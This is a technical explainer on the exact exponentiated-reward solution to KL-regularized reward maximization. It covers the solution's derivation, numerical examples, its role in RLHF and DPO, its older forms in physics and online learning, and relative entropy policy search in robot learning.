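# The closed-form optimum of KL-regularized reward maximization before DPO

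## Maximizing reward while staying close to a reference policy

KL-regularized reward maximization is a way to improve a system that already behaves reasonably well. A designer scores the system's outputs and trains it to maximize the score minus a penalty for departing from its original behavior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Roboticists and control theorists worked with the idea before it became a standard part of turning text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT.

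Unlike most training problems in machine learning, this one has an exact solution. The optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each output by an exponential of its score, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This formula was already old when *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., May 2023) solved it for the score and used the result to train language models directly on human comparisons. The paper's method, DPO, spread widely.

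### Policies and rewards

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that find a good policy by taking actions, observing the rewards, and making the better actions more likely.

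For a language model, the situation is a prompt x and the action is a response y. The policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model produces y when given x. Models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. The reward r(x,y) is one number for the whole response.

Unlike the thermostat, which starts from nothing, a language model has already been trained on a large body of text, and its designer has good reason to preserve what it learned. The objective therefore penalizes divergence from a fixed reference policy, π_ref. In language-model work, π_ref is usually the model before reinforcement learning. In robot learning, it is often the previous version of the policy or whatever policy collected the data.

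### KL divergence has a direction

For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

For each response, take the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over responses drawn from the new policy, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Swapping the policies generally changes its value, so it is not a true distance, although people often call it one.

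Take a prompt with only two possible responses, "yes" and "no". The reference gives "yes" 90% of the time and the new policy gives each half the time. Then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats,

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

The gap widens as the reference becomes more lopsided. If the reference gives "yes" 99% of the time, the two figures are 1.61 and 0.64. If it never gives "no", the first is infinite and the second is 0.69.

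The objective in this literature puts the new policy first in the KL divergence, an order called reverse KL. It penalizes the policy heavily for producing what the reference almost never produces, and only mildly for dropping things the reference produces often. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that if a response has zero probability under the reference, the optimal policy also gives it zero probability, because no finite reward offsets an infinite penalty. Lambert shows that ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite order, with the training data in place of the reference. The order matters here because the exponential solution depends on putting the new policy first.

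That order is also practical because the average is over the new policy's own responses. An engineer can estimate it by sampling from the model in training and subtracting one log-probability from another.

### The objective, term by term

The KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = E[ r(x,y) ] − β E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ].

The first term is the average reward for responses sampled from the policy, and the second is the divergence penalty. Both are averaged over prompts x from a dataset. The temperature β sets the weight of the penalty, so one more nat of divergence is worth accepting only if it adds at least β to the average reward.

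The reference policy answers the earlier yes-or-no prompt with "yes" 90% of the time. If "no" earns a reward of 1 and "yes" earns 0, four candidate policies score as follows.

| Probability of "no" | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the reference) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 23% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
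| 100% | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 | 0.77 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy is still close to the reference policy and answers "no" about 23% of the time. At β = 0.1, it answers "no" more than 99.9% of the time. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates all its probability on the highest-reward response that the reference policy can produce. It approaches the reference policy as β goes to infinity.

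The mathematics is the same wherever the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same objective for rewards learned from human preferences and for rewards from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give two reasons for the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model, a network trained to imitate human judgments, learned to score. They gathered direct evidence for the second reason by training summarizers against one reward model with penalties of different strengths, then asking people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse even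 as the predicted score kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) add a reason for staying close to the reference policy that is specific to their work on literary style. They asked people to judge only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, and relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic.

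*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a policy kept close to the reference still maximizes a faulty reward if the reward is faulty. It also notes that Hu and colleagues (2025) and Yu and colleagues (2025) successfully trained reasoning models without a KL term. Hu's group used rule-based rewards, which are presumably harder to fool than a reward model learned from human preferences. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still included the penalty as of 2026.

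### One response or a sequence of actions

So far the policy has made one choice and collected one reward, which is called a bandit problem. Most of reinforcement learning deals with a harder problem, in which each action changes the situation the policy faces next. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the usual goal as finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over the whole sequence. The regularized version in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) subtracts a KL penalty at every state the agent visits and discounts later terms so that they count for less.

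Choosing a sequence of actions is harder because an action's value also depends on the rewards that come after it. A robot arm, for example, may have to move away from a ball in order to hit it. The exact solution for the best policy must therefore include future reward as well as immediate reward.

Language models fit either description. Taken whole, a response is a single action. Taken token by token, it is a sequence in which the state is the text so far, and the next state is simply that text with one more token on the end. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, mix the two: they describe a bandit environment, with one prompt, one response and one score, yet apply the KL penalty at each token. The two views agree because the probability of a response is a product over tokens. The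 logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ),

where y_t is the t-th token and y_<t is everything before it. Without discounting, the penalties on the tokens add up exactly to the penalty on the response. This is why the one-shot form suffices for most of the language-model story, while the robotics and control papers need states.

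### A penalty or a limit

One can keep a policy near its reference either by fixing β and accepting whatever divergence results, or by fixing a limit, KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε, and finding the policy with the most reward within it. In theory both methods give the same policies, since a binding limit corresponds to some value of β, but they respond differently when the reward changes. In the yes-or-no example, a limit of 0.51 nats gives a policy that answers "no" 50% of the time, whether that answer earns 1 point or 100. With β fixed at 1, raising the reward from 1 to 100 would change the policy from one that hardly differs from the reference to one that almost always answers "no".

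This sensitivity makes a fixed β hard to choose. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain that an earlier method, trust region policy optimization, imposed a hard limit because it is difficult to find one β that works across problems, or even throughout one training run. They also tried an adaptive version, which halves β when the measured divergence falls well below a target and doubles it when the divergence rises well above. They compared these penalties on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Fixed penalties, with β from 0.3 to 10, averaged between 0.62 and 0.72, and adaptive ones between 0.68 and 0.74. With no restraint, the average was −0.39. Some restraint was therefore essential, but the exact β mattered less than that argument would suggest.

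Unlike the penalty in the objective above, theirs measures KL divergence from the policy just before the latest update, so the reference changes during training. It also takes the old policy as the first argument of the divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues had the same difficulty with language models. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they adjusted β by up to 2% per update to move the divergence toward a chosen target, 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. For summarization they used a fixed β, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

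### The three steps of RLHF

Most people first encounter the objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later work treated the approach of Ouyang and colleagues as standard.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Contractors wrote good responses, and the team trained GPT-3, a pretrained language model, to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The result serves as π_ref and as the starting point for the policy.
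2. **Reward modeling.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' responses. The team trained a second network to predict the rankings.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** On about 31,000 further prompts, the team trained the policy to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty toward π_ref.

The middle step needs a bridge from rankings to numbers, and the Bradley–Terry model supplies it. The model takes the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ to be a function of the difference in their rewards:

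P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give even odds. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To fit the reward model, one makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

−log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

over all pairs, where y_w is the response the person preferred and y_l the one they rejected. The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, about 0.05 when the preferred response leads by 3, and about 3.05 when it trails by 3. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 such pairs.

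The loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the reward. Ouyang and colleagues treated this as a minor practical detail and shifted the scores so that the responses written by contractors averaged zero.

For the last step they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues in 2017. PPO samples outputs from the current policy, raises the probability of those that scored better than expected, and limits how much each update changes the policy. Contractors preferred the responses of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

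PPO was also cumbersome. Besides the policy, it needs the reference policy, the reward model and a network that predicts how much reward to expect, and the policy has to generate new text throughout training. Stiennon and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer took roughly 320 GPU-days.

### The question

These methods approximate a policy whose formula researchers already knew. Rafailov and colleagues credit the exact solution to earlier work and call it straightforward to derive. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* calls it classical and points to relative entropy policy search, a method from robot learning. Ziegler and colleagues gave the formula in 2019 and used it to measure how close PPO had come to the optimum.

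People needed reinforcement learning to approach this optimum largely because the rescaling requires a sum over every response the model could give. The 2019 paper contained the formula, the KL penalty and a four-way version of the comparison loss, and the algebra that joins them into DPO takes a few lines. Why did no one train a language model that way until May 2023?

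## Deriving the optimal policy and what it says

An unrestricted policy can set its probabilities for one prompt without affecting any other, so it is enough to solve the problem one prompt at a time. Dropping x from the notation, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

and the task is to find the probabilities, summing to one, that make J as large as possible.

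### Rewriting the objective

The shortest derivation, which Rafailov and colleagues give in an appendix, moves the reward inside the logarithm. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = β Σ_y π(y) log( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ).

The numerator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Its actual sum is Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), so dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the exponentiated-reward policy:

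π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now write the numerator as Z π*(y). The logarithm splits into log Z, which is the same for every response, and log(π*(y)/π(y)), whose average under π is minus a KL divergence. Hence

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. So π* is the unique optimum, and the best attainable value is β log Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, stresses that the argument needs only this property of KL divergence, without differentiation or convexity theory.

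The identity also implies that every other policy π falls short of the best value by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). A neural network shares parameters across prompts, so it may be unable to represent π* for all of them. In that case, it does best by minimizing its average divergence from π*.

### The same answer from a Lagrange multiplier

The rewriting is quick if one already knows to divide by Z. Calculus finds the answer without that foresight. Attach a multiplier ν to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one:

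L = J(π) − ν( Σ_y π(y) − 1 ).

Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − β − ν = 0,

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) exp(−1 − ν/β).

The last factor is the same for every response, and it must equal 1/Z for the probabilities to sum to one. This makes ν equal to β log Z − β and the policy equal to π*. No probability can be negative, because an exponential is always positive.

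This point is the only maximum. The reward term is linear in the probabilities, and the penalty term has second derivative −β/π(y) in each probability and no cross terms, so J curves downward in every direction.

The derivative condition implies that, at the optimum, r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value, β log Z, for every response. If one response had a higher value than another, shifting a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective. Solving the optimality equation for r gives the log-ratio reward that DPO depends on.

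### An example with three responses

Take a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, and set β to 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | Z = 2.793 | 1.000 |

The expected reward is 0.292 + 2 × 0.529 = 1.350, up from 0.7 under the reference. The KL divergence is

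0.179 log(0.179/0.5) + 0.292 log(0.292/0.3) + 0.529 log(0.529/0.2) ≈ 0.323 nats.

The objective is therefore 1.350 − 0.323 = 1.027, which equals log 2.793, as the derivation requires. The reference policy scores 0.700, choosing at random among the three answers scores 0.930, and always answering C scores 0.391. These policies fall short of 1.027 by 0.327, 0.097 and 0.637, which are their divergences from π*.

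B becomes slightly less likely, from 0.300 to 0.292, even though its reward of 1 is above the reference's average of 0.7. Dividing the formula by π_ref(y) shows that a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 1.027 here. This threshold is above the average because the exponential gives extra weight to high rewards.

Lowering β makes the policy greedier.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Best value, β log Z |
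|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.762 | 0.003 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.764 | 0.915 | 1.306 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.609 | 1.839 |

As β decreases, each additional unit of reward requires a larger increase in KL divergence. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises reward by 0.41 and KL divergence by 0.59 nats. Lowering it further to 0.1 raises reward by only 0.24 and KL divergence by another 0.69 nats.

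Richemond and Maginnis (2017), in *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q*, show that the optimal policy's expected reward can exceed another policy's by at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence between them. For rewards between 0 and 2, the constant is √2, so a divergence of 0.323 nats allows a gain of at most 0.80 in expected reward. The optimal policy at β = 1 gains 0.65.

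### Properties of the optimum

In the ratio of two optimal probabilities, Z drops out:

π*(C) / π*(B) = ( π_ref(C) / π_ref(B) ) × exp( (r(C) − r(B)) / β ).

Under the reference policy, C is two-thirds as likely as B. C's reward is one point higher, so at β = 1 that ratio is multiplied by e, and C becomes 1.81 times as likely as B.

A response with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward, but a high enough reward can make any other response likely, even one that is very rare under the reference. If we add a fourth response, D, with a reward of 100 and a reference probability of one in a million, the optimal policy at β = 1 chooses it almost every time. Language models normally give every token some probability, so in practice the reference makes strange text unlikely but not impossible. For a one-in-a-million response to become as likely as one that the reference almost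 always gives, its reward must be 13.8β higher. That is nearly 14 points at β = 1 but only 1.4 at β = 0.1, and an error in the reward model could produce a 1.4-point difference.

Adding a term that depends only on the prompt to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy, which Rafailov and colleagues prove as a lemma. If all three rewards rise by 5, every weight and Z grow by a factor of e⁵, so the probabilities stay the same. Only the best value of the objective changes, rising by 5. Comparisons can't determine this part of the reward, but it has no effect on the optimal policy.

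Scale does matter: the formula contains only the ratio of reward to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

As β goes to zero, π* narrows to the highest-reward responses, and tied responses keep their relative probabilities under the reference. The best value of the objective, β log Z, then approaches the maximum reward. As β goes to infinity, π* returns to the reference and β log Z falls to the reference's average reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call this smoothed maximum the soft value. Richemond and Maginnis use it to connect the regularized problem to standard Q-learning, which scores each action by the reward to come and picks the action with the highest score. Standard Q-learning is the case where β goes to zero. Robot learning researchers also used log Z to choose β to satisfy a limit on divergence.

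All this assumes that Z is finite. As Dymetman notes, Z is always finite if there are finitely many responses or if the reward has an upper limit. Otherwise, Z can be infinite. For example, suppose the reference policy stops after each token with probability one-half, and the reward is the number of tokens. If β is about 1.44 or lower, Z is infinite, and a policy can raise its objective without limit by writing longer and longer text.

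### Why an exact formula is not a usable model

With only three possible responses, one can compute π* by hand and skip training. For a language model, Z is a sum over every response the model could write. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of exactly 100 tokens. The reward model would have to score each of them, and every prompt has its own Z.

Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, so it can be estimated from samples. The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the reference gives one excellent response, with reward 1, once in a million tries, and every other response has reward 0. Suppose also that β is 0.05, which lies between the two values Ziegler and colleagues used for summarization. The rare response then has a multiplier of exp(20), about 485 million, so Z is about 486, and nearly all of it comes from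 that response. A thousand samples will miss it 99.9% of the time and give an estimate of 1. Rafailov and colleagues say that estimating Z takes a lot of computation even when a learned reward model is available, which makes the formula hard to use in practice.

Knowing Z would still not be enough to generate text. The formula gives the probability of a complete response, while a language model writes one token at a time. The optimal probability of the next token is

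π*(y_t | y_<t) = π_ref(y_t | y_<t) × E_ref[ exp(r/β) | y_≤t ] / E_ref[ exp(r/β) | y_<t ],

where each expectation averages over all the ways the reference might finish the text. In effect, every partial response has a normalizing constant of its own.

For example, suppose that responses A and C both begin with "The" and B begins with the word "A". The reference policy starts with "The" 70% of the time. At β = 1 the optimal policy does so 71% of the time, which is barely different because "The" leads to both the best response and the worst. Where A and C diverge, the probability of continuing toward C rises from 29% to 75%, a change that no adjustment based on the first word alone could reproduce.

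Rejection sampling can sample from π* exactly without knowing Z. It draws a response from the reference, keeps it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise tries again. In the three-response example, it accepts 38% of draws at β = 1 and 25% at β = 0.5. In the one-in-a-million example, it accepts about one draw in a million.

Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, consider exact sampling from π* intractable for agents that act over many steps, even with full access to the model, because the action space is so large and the sequences are so long. To approximate it, they run several copies of a fixed model in parallel and periodically use a second network's prediction of future reward to discard the less promising runs and duplicate the better ones. The result approaches π* as the number of copies grows.

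Strictly, that second network should predict the soft value from each point onward. To save computation, Hwang and colleagues train it on the ordinary reward of single runs, which introduces some bias. In the three-response example, the same shortcut would replace 1.03 with 0.70. In their tests on shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting alone. Given enough computation, it also beat agents trained with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models.

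### Older forms of the formula

Physicists had this formula by the early twentieth century. In statistical mechanics, the Gibbs distribution gives a state with energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the temperature in suitable units. Substituting −r for E and β for T gives π* with a uniform reference. Physicists also proved that the Gibbs distribution minimizes free energy, which is average energy minus T times entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Their proof is close to the first derivation here. It shows that any other distribution's free energy exceeds the minimum by T times its KL divergence from the Gibbs distribution. The terms "temperature" and "partition function" come from this work.

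Dymetman shows that when the reference is uniform over k responses, the KL divergence equals log k minus the policy's entropy. Penalizing divergence is then the same as rewarding entropy, as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does.

Probability theory has a version for any reference distribution P and any bounded quantity X:

log E_P[ e^X ] = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − KL(Q ‖ P) }.

This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Substituting r/β for X and π_ref for P, then multiplying by β, shows that the best value of the objective is β log Z. The name comes from a series of papers on the long-run behavior of random processes that began with *Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time. I. II* (Donsker and Varadhan, 1975).

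*InFlow*, a 2026 paper on seasonal energy storage, uses the formula for two purposes. When X is a reward, the formula gives the value of the best controlled policy, and when X is a cost, it gives the worst case an adversary could create by distorting the probabilities, subject to a KL penalty on the distortion.

The formula also has a converse, which starts from two distributions and recovers their divergence:

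KL(Q ‖ P) = sup over X of { E_Q[X] − log E_P[ e^X ] }.

*An Entropy-Energy Identity for Predictive Kullback-Leibler Regret in Infinitely Divisible Location Models* (2026) traces this form to a later part of the series, Donsker and Varadhan's *Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time. IV* (1983). *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) gives a short proof that the best X is log(Q/P) plus any constant. In reward terms, this X is the log-ratio reward divided by β, up to an additive constant.

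Computer scientists also arrived at the exponential rule through online learning, where a forecaster repeatedly divides its trust among experts and adjusts after seeing how each one did. The exponential-weights algorithm multiplies each expert's probability by exp(−η × loss) and rescales. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski, 2018) credits the algorithm to Vovk (1990) and to Littlestone and Warmuth (1994). It shows that each update minimizes the expected loss plus 1/η times the KL divergence from the previous distribution. With loss equal to −r and η equal to 1/β, this is the KL-regularized objective with its sign reversed. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) derives the same update from mirror descent, a general optimization method, by using negative entropy to measure distance.

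*Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) states a guarantee for the algorithm when rewards are between 0 and B. Over T rounds with n experts, a suitable η keeps the expected total reward within B√(T log n / 2) of the best single expert's. With ten experts, a thousand rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 34. Z is a sum of only ten terms in this case, so it can be computed directly.

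In exponential weights, each round uses the previous round's result as its reference. Van der Hoeven and colleagues note that, with a constant η and no further constraints, this gives the same distribution as one update from the starting point using the total loss. In the three-response example, using the optimum at β = 1 as the new reference and optimizing again with the same rewards gives 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, which is the optimum at β = 0.5 for the original reference. In general, k rounds at temperature β are equivalent to one round at β/k. A penalty for departing from the previous policy, common in robot learning, therefore slows the policy's drift but doesn't limit how far it eventually goes.

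Dymetman concludes that research on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered these results independently. That can't be true of DPO, since Rafailov and colleagues credited earlier work. In 2017, Richemond and Maginnis applied the Donsker–Varadhan formula to policies, with an arbitrary reference. They added that such uses in machine learning were not new and pointed to a 2006 paper.

### Translating the symbols

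The same four quantities appear under different letters.

| Source | Reward r | Reference π_ref | Temperature β | Normalizing constant Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | r | π_ref | β | Z(x) |
| Dymetman | r | a | β, or 1/λ | Z_λ, with logarithm A(λ) |
| Richemond and Maginnis | r, G or Φ | μ or π̃ | β, τ or 1/λ | an integral, written out |
| Hwang and colleagues | r | π | β | left implicit |
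| van der Hoeven and colleagues | −f | P₁ or the previous P_t | 1/η | an integral, written out |

Some of these letters are easy to misread because papers use them differently. Rafailov and colleagues write π_θ for the policy in training, while *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), which derives the same optimum for search agents, writes π_θ for the reference and γ for 1/β. For Hedge, a well-known form of exponential weights, the survey *Online Learning* (2018) defines β as a number between 0 and 1 that the algorithm raises to the power of the loss, rather than as a temperature. A temperature of 1 corresponds to a Hedge β of 0.37.

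Richemond and Maginnis also omit the temperature τ from their general statement, which gives the optimal value as log Z instead of τ log Z. Their later formula for the soft value includes it. The two expressions agree at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, in the three-response example, the correct value is 1.31, but log Z is 2.61, which is higher than the reward of any response.

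## Setting the temperature from a limit on divergence: relative entropy policy search

In the examples so far, the user chose β, which determined the divergence. Robot-learning researchers Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) reversed this order in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (REPS). The user sets how far the policy may move in one update, and the algorithm finds the temperature that moves it that far. The same calculation produces a value function, which extends the formula from single choices to sequences of actions.

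### Losing information in a policy update

A robot learns only from what it has tried. If it switches to whichever action has done best so far, it stops collecting data on the others, so a few unlucky early results can permanently rule out a good action. Peters and colleagues describe this as a loss of information. They also describe a related bias, in which an update based only on returns abandons any state where the robot happens to have tried only bad actions.

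Taking small steps helps, but how they are measured matters. Policy gradient methods change a policy's parameters in the direction that raises reward fastest, and the simplest versions limit the length of that change. But parameter changes of equal length can affect behavior very differently. Suppose a policy picks the first of two actions with probability σ(θ). Raising θ from 0 to 1 moves that probability from 50% to 73%, a divergence of 0.11 nats. Raising θ from 5 to 6 moves it from 99.3% to 99.8%, a divergence of 0.002 nats.

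Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, gave an extreme example with two states. Staying in the first gives a reward of 1 per step, staying in the second gives 2, and moving between them gives nothing. The learner starts out spending 80% of its time in the first state. The ordinary gradient weights each state by how often the learner visits it, so the learner gets better at staying in the first state sooner than at staying in the second. The time it spends in the second state falls from 20% to as little as one part in ten million before it finds the optimal policy. Kakade calculated these gradients exactly, but a learner relying on samples would hardly ever have seen the second state again.

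To address this, Kakade measured steps with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. In the two-state problem, this shortened the time to the optimum by a factor of ten million. In *Covariant Policy Search*, Bagnell and Schneider (2003) derived a metric from the probabilities of whole paths through the environment. Peters and colleagues took from that paper the key insight that Kakade's constraint approximates the KL divergence between the path distributions before and after an update.

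The approximation holds only for small steps. REPS constrains the KL divergence itself, so it can take larger steps and learn from data that another policy collected. Peters (2007) had already presented this as "a cute idea" that allowed "one shot solutions" in a technical report also titled *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, and left applications to future work.

### The constrained problem

Let p(s,a) be the fraction of time that the new policy spends in state s taking action a, and let p_ref(s,a) be the same fraction in the data. REPS maximizes the average reward per step, Σ p(s,a) r(s,a), under three conditions:

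KL(p ‖ p_ref) ≤ ε,

Σ_a′ p(s′,a′) = Σ_{s,a} p(s,a) P(s′|s,a) for every state s′,

Σ_{s,a} p(s,a) = 1.

Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The second condition requires the policy to arrive in each state as often as it is there. Without this condition, the solution could place a robot in high-reward states it cannot reach. When there are many states, REPS enforces the condition only for the averages of chosen state features, which speeds up learning but makes the solution approximate.

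Attach a multiplier β to the divergence limit, V(s′) to the condition for each state, and λ to the last condition. The Lagrangian is

L = Σ p r + β( ε − Σ p log(p/p_ref) ) + Σ_s′ V(s′)( Σ_{s,a} p(s,a) P(s′|s,a) − Σ_a′ p(s′,a′) ) + λ( 1 − Σ p ).

Setting its derivative with respect to p(s,a) to zero gives

δ(s,a) − β log( p(s,a)/p_ref(s,a) ) − β − λ = 0,

where δ(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s).

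The quantity δ is the Bellman error: the immediate reward, plus the value of where the action leads, minus the value of the starting point. Nobody has to put a value function into the problem, because the multipliers V play that role. Solving for p and then dividing by the total for each state gives

p(s,a) = p_ref(s,a) exp(δ(s,a)/β) / Z,

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(δ(s,a)/β) / Σ_b π_ref(b|s) exp(δ(s,b)/β).

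This has the form of the exponentiated-reward policy, with the Bellman error in place of the reward. V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels from the policy, just as a reward term that depends only on the prompt does. The value of the next state remains, so a robot arm gets credit for drawing back before it hits a ball.

The divergence limit also covers more than it does in the one-shot problem. Writing μ for the fraction of time spent in each state,

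KL(p ‖ p_ref) = KL(μ ‖ μ_ref) + E_μ[ KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) ) ].

A slight change in actions can therefore use up the whole allowance if it takes the robot into unfamiliar states.

### Finding the temperature

Substituting the solution back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the multipliers alone, called the dual:

g(β,V) = βε + β log Z, with Z = Σ_{s,a} p_ref(s,a) exp(δ(s,a)/β).

Minimizing the dual function g gives both the temperature and the value function. Because g is convex, a standard optimizer can find its global minimum. The conference paper misplaces a factor of the temperature in both derivatives of g, and Peters and colleagues corrected the error in a later copy.

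The three-response example shows how the dual picks a temperature. With only one state, the value terms cancel and δ is simply the reward. The slope of g is then

dg/dβ = ε − KL(π* ‖ π_ref),

where π* is the optimal policy at temperature β. The slope is zero where the divergence equals the limit.

| β | β log Z | g with ε = 0.323 | g with ε = 0.915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.605 | 1.685 | 1.833 |
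| 0.5 | 1.306 | 1.468 | **1.764** |
| 1 | 1.027 | **1.350** | 1.942 |
| 2 | 0.861 | 1.507 | 2.691 |

A divergence limit of 0.323 nats gives a temperature of 1, and a limit of 0.915 gives 0.5. The minimum of g equals the expected reward of the resulting policy, which is 1.350 for the first limit and 1.764 for the second. With the same limits, multiplying all the rewards by ten would raise the temperatures to 10 and 5 but leave both policies unchanged. Always answering C gives a divergence of 1.609 nats, so a limit above that does not constrain the policy, and the minimum moves to β = 0.

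For real problems, REPS replaces the sum in Z with an average over N observed transitions, (1/N) Σ_i exp(δ_i/β), so it needs neither a model of the environment nor a list of every state and action. The divergence limit makes this estimate less fragile than a small fixed β would, because it keeps a few samples from getting nearly all the weight. Measured by entropy, N samples reweighted within a limit of ε are worth at least N exp(−ε) equally weighted samples, which is 724 out of 1,000 at ε = 0.323 and 400 at ε = 0.915. However, no limit can help with a good action that is missing from the data.

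Random transitions cause a different error. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2, and the other terms in its Bellman error δ are zero. The correct δ is 1, which gives a weight of 2.72 at β = 1. An algorithm that estimates δ from a single transition assigns a weight of either 1 or 7.39, which averages 4.19, so it gives too much weight to actions with uncertain outcomes. REPS reduces this error by averaging δ over repeated visits to the same state and action, but such repeats are rare in continuous spaces.

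The user still has to choose ε. Peters and colleagues advise choosing it based on the problem and the number of samples, and warn that too large a value can destroy the policy. In their tutorial slides, *Policy Search*, Peters and Neumann also consider the right degree of greediness specific to the problem. They show that small steps preserve exploration but slow learning, while large steps end exploration and make the policy settle too early on a poor solution.

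### The new policy as the old one plus a correction

When the data come from the previous policy, π_old, taking logarithms of the REPS solution gives

log π_new(a|s) = log π_old(a|s) + δ(s,a)/β − b(s).

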